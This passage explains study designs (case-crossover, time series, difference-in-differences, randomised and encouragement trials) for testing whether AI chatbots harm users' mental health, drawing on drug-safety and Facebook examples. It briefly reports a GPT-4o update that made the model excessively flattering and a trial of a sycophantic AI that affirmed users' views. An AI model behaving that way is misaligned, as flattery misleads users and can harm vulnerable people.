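The chatbot appears to become more protective as it spreads, but only because the healthier non-users have become users. In another town, the last non-users might be people who are content with their friends and see no need for a chatbot, and the bias would instead make the chatbot look more harmful.

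Matching would solve this problem if researchers knew who was ill, poor or isolated, but there would be few non-users to match. In the late-adoption column, only 5,000 non-users resemble the 85,000 users, so each stands in for 17 users. At a rate of 1%, those non-users would have about 50 cases, and chance could raise or lower that by 14. Scaling up to the size of the user group gives an expected 850 cases, give or take about 240, so a real increase of 20% among users could easily go unnoticed.

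A new-user design has a similar problem, because people who start using chatbots after most of their friends may differ from earlier users. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may still have had some exposure to AI, through AI-written answers in a search engine or advice that a friend got from ChatGPT.

Researchers can keep a larger comparison group by defining the exposure more narrowly. Most American teenagers use chatbots, but only about a fifth of the young people in McBain and colleagues' survey had asked one for mental health advice. Many of the others probably use chatbots for homework, and a study could match some of them with advice seekers who were similarly distressed beforehand. This would show the effect of asking a chatbot for advice, but not the overall effect of having chatbots.

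## Comparing the same people over time and across releases

Non-users who resemble users are getting harder to find, so investigators may do better to compare users with themselves at times when they were not using the AI or were using an earlier version of it. If someone has been poor or depressed for years, that history can't explain why a crisis came this month rather than last month, because it was present in both.

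### Phone calls and collisions

Epidemiologists study brief exposures and sudden events with the *case-crossover* design, which Maclure developed in 1991, according to *Medication use and the risk of motor vehicle collision in West Virginia*. They include only people who had the event, and compare each person's exposure just before it with their exposure at an earlier time.

Redelmeier and Tibshirani (1997), in *Association Between Cellular-Telephone Calls and Motor Vehicle Collisions*, studied 699 Toronto drivers who had mobile phones and had been in collisions with property damage but no injuries. They used billing records to check whether each driver had been on the phone in the ten minutes before the collision and in the same ten minutes the previous day.

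| | On the phone the day before | Not on the phone the day before |
|---|---|---|
| On the phone just before the collision | 13 | 157 |
| Not on the phone just before the collision | 24 | 505 |

The calculation leaves out the 13 drivers who phoned in both periods and the 505 who phoned in neither, because their phone use did not change. That leaves 181 *discordant pairs*, drivers who phoned in one period but not the other. If calls had no effect, these drivers would have been about equally likely to phone in either period, but 157 phoned just before the collision and 24 the day before, a ratio of 6.5.

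The ratio of 6.5 is too high if some drivers were not driving the day before and so had less reason to use a mobile phone. In a pilot survey of 100 people, 35% had not driven during the earlier period. Redelmeier and Tibshirani therefore divided 6.5 by 1.5 (1/0.65), which gives a relative risk of 4.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 6.5. They also asked drivers who had phoned in either period whether they had been driving both times. Among the 72 who were confident that they had, the relative risk was 7.0, with an interval wide enough to include 4.3 (3.7 to 15.5). These drivers were recalling an ordinary day more than a year earlier.

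Timing errors could also have inflated the result. About 39% of the drivers called emergency services after the collision, and a call made a minute after it could be mistaken for one made a minute before. Redelmeier and Tibshirani made this mistake less likely by using the earliest time when sources disagreed about when a collision happened. Investigators using chat logs face the same problem when deciding whether a conversation came before or after a crisis began.

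Comparing drivers with themselves removes the influence of age, eyesight and temperament, but not of anything that changes from day to day. Redelmeier and Tibshirani warn that emotional stress may make people both phone more and drive worse. The timing of the calls suggests that stress isn't the whole explanation. The relative risk was 4.8 for calls within five minutes of the collision but only 1.3 for calls more than 15 minutes before it, whereas stress that lasted all day should have raised the risk for the earlier calls too. A briefer problem, such as getting lost and calling for directions, could still account for part of the effect.

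### Exposures that suit the design

Phone calls suit this design because they start and stop, and any danger ends soon after the call does. According to *Risk Factors for Road-Traffic Injuries Associated with E-Bike*, the exposure must vary over time, and its effect must be short-lived and not build up or carry over into later periods. Studies of medicines often leave a gap, called a *washout*, between the two periods so that a drug taken in the first is no longer acting in the second. *Prescription medicine use by pedestrians* tried 90 gap lengths, from 30 to 119 days, because no single length suits every drug.

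Comparing people with themselves over time works poorly when their exposure is steady. *A comparison of pharmacoepidemiological study designs in medication use and traffic safety* examined road accidents and SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, in the same population. Comparing drivers who had accidents with other people gave an odds ratio of 2.03. Comparing regular SSRI users with themselves gave 1.00, with an interval of 0.69 to 1.46. Perhaps depression rather than the drug explained the first result, and the second comparison removed the effect of depression. But someone who takes a pill every day is exposed in both periods, so a constant effect of the drug would also have disappeared.

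The same would happen with someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for months. A case-crossover study could show whether people are more likely to harm themselves in the hours after a conversation than at other times, but not whether six months of conversations had drawn someone into a delusion, because that effect builds gradually and often has no clear starting date.

Growing use also biases the comparison. Suppose 20% of people use a chatbot in one week and 25% do six months later, because more people have signed up. A study comparing the later week with the earlier one would find a ratio of about 1.3 even if the chatbot were harmless. One remedy, the *case-time-control* design, divides this ratio by the same ratio for people who had no crisis. This reintroduces a separate comparison group, but only to measure the trend in use.

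### Distress that comes first

The greatest danger in comparing people with themselves is that the early stages of the harm may cause the exposure. Isotretinoin, the acne drug used earlier to illustrate confounding by indication, shows how. Sundström and colleagues (2010) followed 5,756 people in Sweden who took it in the 1980s. Karolinska Institutet (2010) reports that 128 of them were admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. *Non-psychotropic medication and risk of suicide or attempted suicide* gives the ratio of attempts to the number expected from general-population rates.

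| Period | Observed-to-expected ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before treatment | 0.99 | 0.65 to 1.44 |
| The year before treatment | 1.57 | 0.86 to 2.63 |
| Up to six months after treatment | 1.78 | 1.04 to 2.85 |
| Three years after treatment | 1.04 | 0.74 to 1.43 |

An analyst who compared the six months after treatment with the period three years before it would conclude that the drug had raised the risk by 80%. Compared with the year before treatment, the increase is only 13%. The risk was already rising before treatment, perhaps because severe acne both made patients miserable and led them to see a doctor. The later fall could mean that the drug's effect wore off, that their skin improved or that a bad period in their lives had ended.

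Sundström and colleagues also compared the same patients before and after treatment. They found 0.86 more first attempts per 1,000 person-years afterwards, with an interval from 0.78 fewer to 2.50 more. They concluded that an additional risk from the drug "cannot be established" (quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Isotretinoin and suicide risk*). MDedge notes that the rise before treatment was not statistically significant either, so the data don't prove that the distress came first. *Risk of Suicide and Psychiatric Disorders Among Isotretinoin Users* later combined 24 studies of about 1.6 million people and found no increase in the relative risk of suicide.

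Someone who turns to a chatbot as a crisis builds is like a patient who seeks treatment as acne gets worse. Suppose that 10% of people who attempt suicide have long late-night chats in an ordinary week, and 30% do in the week before the attempt because they can't sleep and don't want to wake anyone. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on whether they make an attempt. Among 1,000 people who did, about 270 would have chatted late only in the final week and about 70 only in the earlier one. The ratio is 3.9, close to the one for phone calls and collisions, but it arises entirely because people chat more as the crisis builds.

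Choosing an earlier period within the same crisis would reduce this bias. An investigator could compare chatbot use in the two hours before an attempt with use in the same two hours on the previous night, when the person was probably already in distress. This comparison would detect only an immediate effect, and would still be misleading if people turned to the chatbot because that night was worse.

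### Interrupted time series

Users decide when to open a chatbot, but they don't decide when its developer replaces the model. An *interrupted time series* uses such a date. Investigators measure the rate of harm repeatedly before and after the change, project the earlier trend forward and compare the projection with what happened. A simple version is

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *ds*

Here *y* is the rate at time *t*, *a* is the starting level and *b* is the trend before the change. The immediate jump is *c*, the change in slope is *d* and the time since the change is *s*. The last two terms are zero before the change.

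Suppose a chatbot's users have 40 cases of some harm per million in the first month, and the rate rises by 2 a month to 62 in the twelfth. The company then releases a new model, and the rate averages 73 over the next six months, 22 more than the previous year's average of 51. If the old trend had continued, the average over those six months would have been 69, which leaves only 4 of the 22 to explain.

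The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else affecting the count changed on the same date. The second assumption is hard to meet when a launch brings in new users and heavy press coverage. Investigators can check for this by also tracking a count that the launch should not affect and seeing whether it changes too.

### Staggered rollouts and Facebook

Investigators get a better comparison when a company releases a product in some places before others. They can measure how much the harm rate changes where the product has been released and subtract the change over the same period where it isn't available yet. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, doesn't require the two places to start with the same rate, but it assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the product their rates would have changed by the same amount.

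Facebook spread through American colleges in this way, opening at Harvard in February 2004 and reaching other colleges over the next two and a half years, before opening to the public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) worked out when Facebook arrived at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, and combined those dates with more than 430,000 answers to a national student health survey. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile.

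After Facebook arrived at a college, an index of poor mental health rose there by 0.085 standard deviations more than the trend at other colleges would have predicted. That is equivalent to an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone on campus, including students who didn't join but whose friends did. Comparing users with non-users at the same college would have missed any harm to non-users who felt left out.

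Facebook reached more selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. Dean Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that the gap between the first and last groups of colleges was about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook. The study that produced this estimate therefore relies on students at places like Harvard and Duke changing in parallel with students at community colleges. Without the first group, the estimate drops to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.14.

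Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose depression rises from 30% to 33% at early colleges, and from 20% to 22% at colleges still waiting for Facebook. Depression rises 1 percentage point more at the early colleges, which an analyst would attribute to Facebook. But both shares grew by a tenth, so an analyst using ratios would find no effect. When groups start at different levels, their trends can't be parallel on both scales unless neither group changes.

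Braghieri and colleagues tested their result in several ways, including allowing each group of colleges its own steady trend and comparing students at the same college who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. They told Eckles that leaving out the first group could make the effect look too small, because those students had the longest exposure and more of them were vulnerable. Eckles accepts that 0.059 and 0.085 may not really differ, but he doubts that the colleges are similar enough for either figure to be strong evidence. His doubt seems justified, though the design is still much better than asking depressed students how often they go online.

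ChatGPT opened to the general public in November 2022, so researchers can't compare colleges that got it early with colleges that got it late. Some later changes affected only some users. In October 2025 Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, said that under-18s would lose access to its open-ended chats before the end of November. Researchers could compare the change in 16- and 17-year-olds' mental health with the change among 18- and 19-year-olds, provided that few users lied about their age and the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. This would measure the effect of losing the chatbot, which may not be the opposite of the effect of starting to use it.

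### Model releases and online posts

Researchers can treat several changes to OpenAI's GPT-4o as natural experiments. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May 2024. An update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users protested.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. The share about using the chatbot for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. The share about feeling attached to it grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. According to the researchers' statistical model, both shares turned upward at GPT-4o's launch.

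The 13 May date is approximate. The model could place a change of direction on only 12 dates, all major releases chosen by the researchers, who had also smoothed the data with a 30-day average. The model might therefore have chosen 13 May even if the real turning point came a few weeks earlier or later. OpenAI had also introduced a memory feature in April 2024, which could have made the chatbot feel more like a companion. Dai and colleagues mention this overlap and make no formal causal claim.

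The study also measured what people posted, which can differ greatly from what they did. In the week after GPT-5's release, at least 30% of complaints about it involved emotional support or attachment, but OpenAI's earlier research had found that only 1.9% of messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. People post about what they find new or upsetting, and posts saying that ChatGPT helped someone through a hard time count towards the rise just as posts describing harm do. The forum can still serve as an early warning. Dai and colleagues show that a monitoring system could have flagged the growth in therapy posts by 29 October 2024, early enough for someone to start collecting data on outcomes.

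The April 2025 update was too brief to reveal much about rare harms, although it looks like a cleaner experiment because it was abrupt and OpenAI soon reversed it. At the worldwide suicide rate, 900 million users would have about 1,540 suicides in an ordinary week, and chance alone could move that number by about 77 in either direction. Even with a complete record of deaths, a week-long change would have to raise or lower suicides by about 5% to stand out. ChatGPT had fewer users at the time, so the true threshold was higher. If a flattering chatbot causes harm over weeks, many of the resulting cases would also appear after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

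### When companions change or disappear

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI companion, and ran an interrupted time series analysis on 19 of them. They used software to look for signs of distress in 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To account for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

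After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 5.8%. The estimated increase in the odds of suicidal expression was 11.5%, with an interval from a 1% decrease to a 25% increase. If 2% of posts had contained suicidal expression before the disruption, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the share to about 2.2%.

The type of change seemed to matter more. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 46% more (interval 10% to 91%) after disruptions that removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic role-play, than after other disruptions. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. Stress faded slightly over the following days.

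Selection may have exaggerated these effects. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off users' access to the companion altogether or drew a documented negative reaction. They left out changes that users accepted quietly, so a company should not expect the average effect from its next update. They acknowledge this limitation, and also that some changes had no clear starting date.

The mix of people posting may also have changed. The researchers measured whole forums, not individuals, so if contented users stayed silent while upset users posted ten times a day, the share of distressed posts would rise without anyone feeling worse. Following the same accounts before and after each change would help separate a change in who posts from a change in how people feel. The software may also have classified angry complaints about a lost companion as signs of mental illness.

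In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) split a time series of posts from a forum for people with AI partners at GPT-5's release. They collected the forum's highest-scoring and newest posts in late 2025, then added others by following individual users. The newest posts all came from after the release, whereas older posts were more likely to have been included because they were popular. The sampling alone could therefore produce a change in tone.

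Even a perfectly measured rise in distress after a companion is withdrawn wouldn't show that it had been good for its users. People may suffer when they lose something that was helping them or something they had become unhealthily dependent on. Investigators can't tell which from two weeks of posts. They would need to know how the same people were doing before they started using the companion and months after they lost it.

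### Do cases cluster after GPT-4o?

Most known cases of AI psychosis date from after GPT-4o's launch, which some people take as evidence against the model. Bergson and colleagues searched Vanderbilt patients' notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 and found 28 cases, 24 of them recorded after the launch. But 57% of the days in the study also came after the launch, so about 16 of the 28 cases would fall there even if use had been constant.

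ChatGPT use grew over this period. Suppose it had 140 million weekly users from December 2022 to the end of 2023, which overstates its early popularity, then grew steadily to 850 million in December 2025 and levelled off. About 84% of all the time people spent as weekly users would then fall after GPT-4o's launch. If the risk per user never changed, we would expect 23 or 24 of the 28 cases in that period, almost exactly the number recorded. Use among Vanderbilt's patients may have grown differently, but growth alone could plausibly explain the whole cluster.

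This calculation doesn't show that GPT-4o left the risk unchanged either. If the risk per user had doubled at its launch, between 25 and 26 of the 28 cases would be expected after the launch, only about two more than if the risk had stayed the same. The actual split, four cases before and 24 after, is consistent with anything from a 60% fall in the rate per user to a more than fourfold rise. The earlier period has too few users and too few cases to provide a useful baseline.

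Publicity would also push the dates later. The earliest news report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that Dai and colleagues know of appeared in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025, a year after GPT-4o's launch, so clinicians may have asked about chatbots more often after that. A clinical note also gives the date someone saw a doctor, which may be months after the delusion began. The start dates in the Human Line Project's accounts, mostly between April and September 2025, avoid that delay but not the influence of publicity on who came forward.

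The period after GPT-4o's launch also includes a lot of time when people were using other models. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, and under the same assumptions about growth, nearly half of the user-time since GPT-4o's launch came after that. The Vanderbilt notes name ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. To test whether GPT-4o was unusually dangerous, investigators would have to know which model each patient used and how many other people were using that model at the time.

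### Counting users of each version

Companies could supply those denominators by publishing weekly user counts for each version. The invented figures below show what these counts would add when a company replaces an old model with a new one over a month.

| Month | Users of old version | Cases | Users of new version | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rollout | 200 million | 20 | 0 | 0 |
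| During the rollout | 150 million | 30 | 150 million | 30 |
| After the rollout | 0 | 0 | 400 million | 80 |

The number of cases rose from 20 to 80, but the number of users doubled, so the rate per user only doubled, from 1 case per 10 million to 2. A critic who looked only at the number of cases might blame the new version for quadrupling the harm. Without separate counts for each version, even the doubled rate would look like an effect of the new version. But during the rollout the rate was 2 per 10 million for both versions, so something else must have doubled it, such as publicity that prompted more people to report cases.

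The counts would have to distinguish updates that share a name, because the flattering version of April 2025 was still called GPT-4o. Breaking the counts down by age, country and amount of use would help investigators check whether the two groups were alike. Investigators would also need to know which version was involved in each case, and a chat log or account record could show this more reliably than a patient's memory.

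Per-version counts are most useful while the company decides who gets which model. Once users can choose, the groups are no longer comparable. Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o described it as a friend or companion. If the people who stay with an old model are more attached to it and more isolated than those who accept its replacement, they may have more crises even if the two models are equally safe.

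## Randomly assigning access or features

A company can prevent self-selection by letting chance decide which users get which model. In a *randomised trial*, researchers use the equivalent of a coin toss to divide people into groups, called *arms*, and give each arm something different. A coin toss can't depend on whether someone is lonely, depressed or attached to a chatbot, or on traits that nobody measured, so on average the arms start out with the same risk. In the equation from the beginning, *R*₀ − *C*, the gap that would have existed anyway, averages zero.

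Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 volunteers have depression they have never mentioned to anyone. If a trial randomly assigns half the volunteers to each arm, each arm will usually get between 961 and 1,039 of the 2,000. Matching could have balanced them only if somebody had recorded their depression. The split can be much less even in a small trial. If 10 of 50 volunteers are depressed, 8 or more of them will land in the same arm about one time in 14. Confidence intervals account for this kind of chance imbalance but not for confounding.

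Trials are slow and expensive, and they need participants who accept random assignment. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* describes a trial of Wysa, a mental health chatbot, among patients waiting for talking therapy in London. The researchers screened 2,161 patients, but only 76 entered the trial, and the researchers lost contact with 30 of them. Depression changed by about the same amount in both groups, but a trial that small could easily have missed a substantial benefit or harm.

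### Varenicline and suicidal behaviour

Varenicline, which Pfizer sold in the US as Chantix, helps people stop smoking by blocking nicotine's effects on the brain. In 2009 the FDA gave it a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, after reports of suicidal tendencies, hostility and depression among patients (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*).

The reports couldn't show whether varenicline was to blame. Smokers die by suicide more often than non-smokers, partly because smoking is more common among people with mental illness, so comparing varenicline users with the general population could have made a harmless drug look dangerous. Smokers who weren't trying to quit would also have been a poor comparison group, because some people become depressed or suicidal when they try to quit, with or without medicine, according to FDA (2016) guidance.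 The investigators needed to compare varenicline users with people who were trying to quit without it.

The FDA ordered Pfizer to run a trial with GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of bupropion (Zyban), another stop-smoking drug with the same warning. The trial, called EAGLES, ran from November 2011 to January 2015, according to *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES*. Researchers in 16 countries randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo for 12 weeks, and followed them for another 12. About half the smokers had a psychiatric diagnosis. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew who got which treatment. The table gives the share of each group that had a clinically significant psychiatric event, such as severe agitation or suicidal behaviour.

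| | Varenicline | Bupropion | Nicotine patch | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No psychiatric diagnosis | 3.1% | 3.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 12.2% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 9.5% |

In every arm, people with a psychiatric diagnosis had two to four times as many events as people without one, a far bigger difference than any between the treatments. Events were slightly less common on varenicline than on the placebo among people without a diagnosis, but 2.7 percentage points more common among people with one. With about 1,000 diagnosed people in each of these two arms, the true difference for them could be from roughly zero to 5.4 points, so EAGLES ruled out a very large increase but not a smaller one.

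Pfizer had asked the FDA to drop the boxed warning in 2014, citing earlier trials and observational studies, but the agency's advisers voted to wait for EAGLES. In September 2016, 10 of 19 advisers voted for removal, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*. The FDA removed the boxed warning that December and kept a less prominent warning on the label. The boxed warning may have discouraged some smokers from taking an effective drug during its seven years on the label. Among EAGLES participants without a psychiatric diagnosis, 25% of those on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 11% of those on placebo.

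The result also depends on which events count. EAGLES counted only moderate and severe psychiatric events in its main analysis and found no significant increase with bupropion. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a review that took over 95% of its psychiatric data from EAGLES, also counted milder events and concluded that bupropion increases psychiatric events.

Even EAGLES was too small to study suicide itself. Its participants contributed about 3,700 person-years, in which 0.3 suicides would be expected at the worldwide rate. The researchers also excluded anyone they judged to be at imminent risk of suicide or self-harm, according to *Factors associated with the efficacy of smoking cessation treatments*.

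### Antidepressants in young people

Randomised trials have also revealed a harm that counting the affected patients could not have established. If 4% of teenagers on an antidepressant became suicidal, their doctors could reasonably blame the depression instead of the drug.

The FDA pooled 24 trials that had randomly assigned about 4,400 young patients to an antidepressant or a placebo. *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* reports that about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide. If the two groups were equal in size, about 88 patients on an antidepressant and 44 on a placebo had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. A second analysis, with different statistical methods, found 3% and 2%.

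No single trial could have shown this, because the 24 trials had an average of 183 patients each, and a typical one would have had about four cases on the drug and two on the placebo. *Suicide in pediatrics* describes the boxed warning for children and adolescents that the FDA ordered in October 2004. The FDA extended the warning to people aged 18 to 24 in 2007.

People still dispute whether the warning did more good than harm. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* argues that the warning led to fewer prescriptions and less suicidal thinking and behaviour, but more suicides. The trials can't settle this, because no participant died. There is also no randomised comparison of the warning, since the FDA issued it to the whole country at once.

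### How many people a trial needs

If a harm affects a share *p*₀ of people in one arm and *p*₁ in the other, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The factor of 7.85 gives the researchers an 80% probability of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

| Harm without the chatbot | Harm with it | People per arm | Expected cases in the two arms |
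|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 20 and 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 20 per 100,000 | 235,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 10 per 100,000 | 12 per 100,000 | 4.3 million | 430 and 520 |

Detecting a doubling of the harm rate takes 60 to 70 cases in total, however rare the harm is. If the harm is ten times rarer, it therefore takes about ten times as many people to produce that many cases. Smaller effects are much harder to detect, as the last row shows.

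The third row's rate, 10 per 100,000, is close to the yearly suicide rate, so a trial measuring suicide would have to follow 470,000 people for a year. Academic trials are much smaller. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten trials that measured depression, with a total of 1,301 participants. Paying half of the 470,000 people $40 a week to give up chatbots for a year would cost researchers about $490 million. But 470,000 people are only 0.05% of ChatGPT's weekly users, so OpenAI could run a trial of that size by changing what some of its users see.

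Studying people at high risk would reduce the number of participants needed. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* reports an average of 862 suicides per 100,000 person-years in trials of antidepressants and placebos. At that rate, a trial with about 2,700 people per arm could detect a doubling within a year. The true rate is probably lower because, according to the review, scaling up from trials lasting a few weeks exaggerates it. Such trials also usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal.

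Most researchers choose a milder outcome instead. Every participant's score on a loneliness questionnaire provides information, so about 175 people per arm are enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. But a chatbot could make most people slightly less lonely and still push a few into a crisis, and average loneliness scores would not reveal this.

### Trials that compare kinds of chatbot use

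The best-known chatbot trial is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

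With time spent chatting held constant, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. People assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Holding time constant is risky here because the type of chatbot affected how long people chatted. People who typed averaged 4.4 minutes a day, while those who used the engaging voice averaged 6.2. Adjusting for something that the assignment changed can bring back the bias that random assignment removed.

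People who chatted longer were lonelier and socialised less, and this finding attracted the most concern. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led to longer chats instead of the other way round. Averaged over all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the trial. Every arm used a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether the same would have happened without one. They mention holidays and the season as possible explanations.

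Comparing kinds of chatbot is still useful to a developer choosing a design. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal dilemmas with an AI for three weeks. Participants given a version that affirmed their views rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those given a neutral version. The trial of 1,364 people also had a group without AI, but its main results compare the AI versions with each other.

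### Trials with a no-chatbot arm

Several trials published in 2026 compare using a chatbot with not using one. In Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users agreed to be paid to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to abstain for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked access to the assistants. Participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

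People who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations (margin of error about ±0.09). They also reported meeting more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Their emotional state did not change significantly.

Dropouts could have affected this result. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, abstaining would look better than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for dropouts, but reweighting can correct only for what researchers measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced how they answered questions about loneliness.

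Other trials gave people a chatbot instead of taking one away. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to a well-being app called Flourish or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings and a larger fall in loneliness than those on the waiting list, but the groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety. Two of the authors work for the app's developer. Unlike those on the waiting list, students with the app also had a reason to expect improvement.

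A trial's result can depend on what the comparison group is given to do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Some chatted with a supportive chatbot, some texted a student they didn't know, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood more than journaling did but was no better for loneliness.

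The evidence on depression is mixed. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Scores on one depression questionnaire fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group given neither, but the groups did not differ significantly on a second depression questionnaire or on measures of anxiety and well-being. Yesil (2026), in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports that a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers.

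These trials provide little information about serious harm. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but only 104 of their participants used a chatbot. If 3% of such users came to serious harm within three weeks, a trial of that size would still have about a 4% chance of recording no cases. Kuta and colleagues also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment.

### Random rollouts and encouragement

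A developer with a new safety feature, such as a prompt to take a break during a long conversation, could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Companies often release features gradually, so randomizing the order would take little extra work. Investigators wouldn't need national background rates to estimate the expected number of harms, because they could use the number among the other half of the users. Publicity or a change of season would affect both halves equally.

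Suppose a randomly chosen half of ChatGPT's 900 million users got a feature intended to prevent suicide. At the worldwide rate, each half would have about 40,000 suicides a year without the feature. The feature would have to prevent about 800 of the deaths in its half, or 2%, for a year-long trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If the other half got the feature after four weeks, it would have to prevent about 7% of deaths in that time. Investigators would also have to link accounts to death records. Counting worrying conversations would be easier but could mislead them, because a feature that annoyed people into hiding their suicidal thoughts would look like a success.

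When a company can't control who uses something, it can randomly choose whom to encourage. In an *encouragement design*, investigators compare everyone who received the encouragement with everyone who didn't, whether or not they acted on it. Suppose a company offers a free month of a companion feature to 100,000 randomly chosen people. Of these, 40% use the feature, compared with 20% of another 100,000 who get no offer. A year later, 1.1% of the first group and 1.0% of the second have come to some harm. The estimated effect of the feature is

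(1.1% − 1.0%) / (40% − 20%) = 0.5%

In other words, among people who used the feature because of the offer, it harmed an additional 5 in every 1,000. This calculation assumes that the offer affected harm only by changing who used the feature, and that it discouraged nobody from using it. An email asking "Feeling lonely?" might upset people who never try the feature, which would break the first assumption. The result may also not apply to people who would have sought out the feature anyway. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* gives some reason to expect they would respond differently.

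Encouragement designs need very large samples because most people don't change their behavior in response to the encouragement. If the companion feature doubled each user's risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, investigators would need about 510,000 people per arm to detect the increase with this offer, compared with 23,500 if they could control who used the feature. Zhao and colleagues' trial used a similar design with much stronger encouragement. Of the people who finished the two-week arm, 81% fully abstained, probably helped by the $80 bonus and the blocked websites.

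### Ethical objections

Researchers should not assign people to a chatbot that they believe will hurt them. A trial is easier to defend when nobody knows which group will do better, and an independent committee can stop it early if one group does clearly worse. Withholding a promising safety feature is also open to objection, because someone may die without it. But safety features can do harm too. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might leave some users with nobody to talk to. If a company doesn't yet know whether a feature works, giving it to everyone is also an experiment, but it has no comparison group to show the feature's effect.

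Consent is a harder problem. In 2014 many people objected when they learned that Facebook had altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether this affected the emotions in their posts. Defenders of such tests reply that companies constantly change their products for everyone without asking, and that a randomised test at least shows whether a change did damage. This is a good argument for comparing two versions the company would be willing to release anyway. It is much weaker if researchers deliberately make a product worse or link chat accounts to medical records, and users should be able to refuse either.

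Excluding people in crisis protects them from the risks of a trial, but they still use chatbots outside it, and the trial doesn't measure how the chatbots affect them. A rollout that compared two acceptable versions could include them, with the same access to crisis support in both arms.

Developers also have a financial interest in the results of trials that only they can run. With varenicline, the FDA addressed this conflict of interest by ordering the companies to run the trial and then reviewing the findings itself. A chatbot regulator could do the same, but it would have to work faster. The EAGLES trial led to a new label seven years after the warning, and chatbots change much faster than drugs. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their studies in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. If a company randomised the order in which users received each major release, it could collect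 evidence on a model while people were still using it.

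## A full example: crash rates of automated cars

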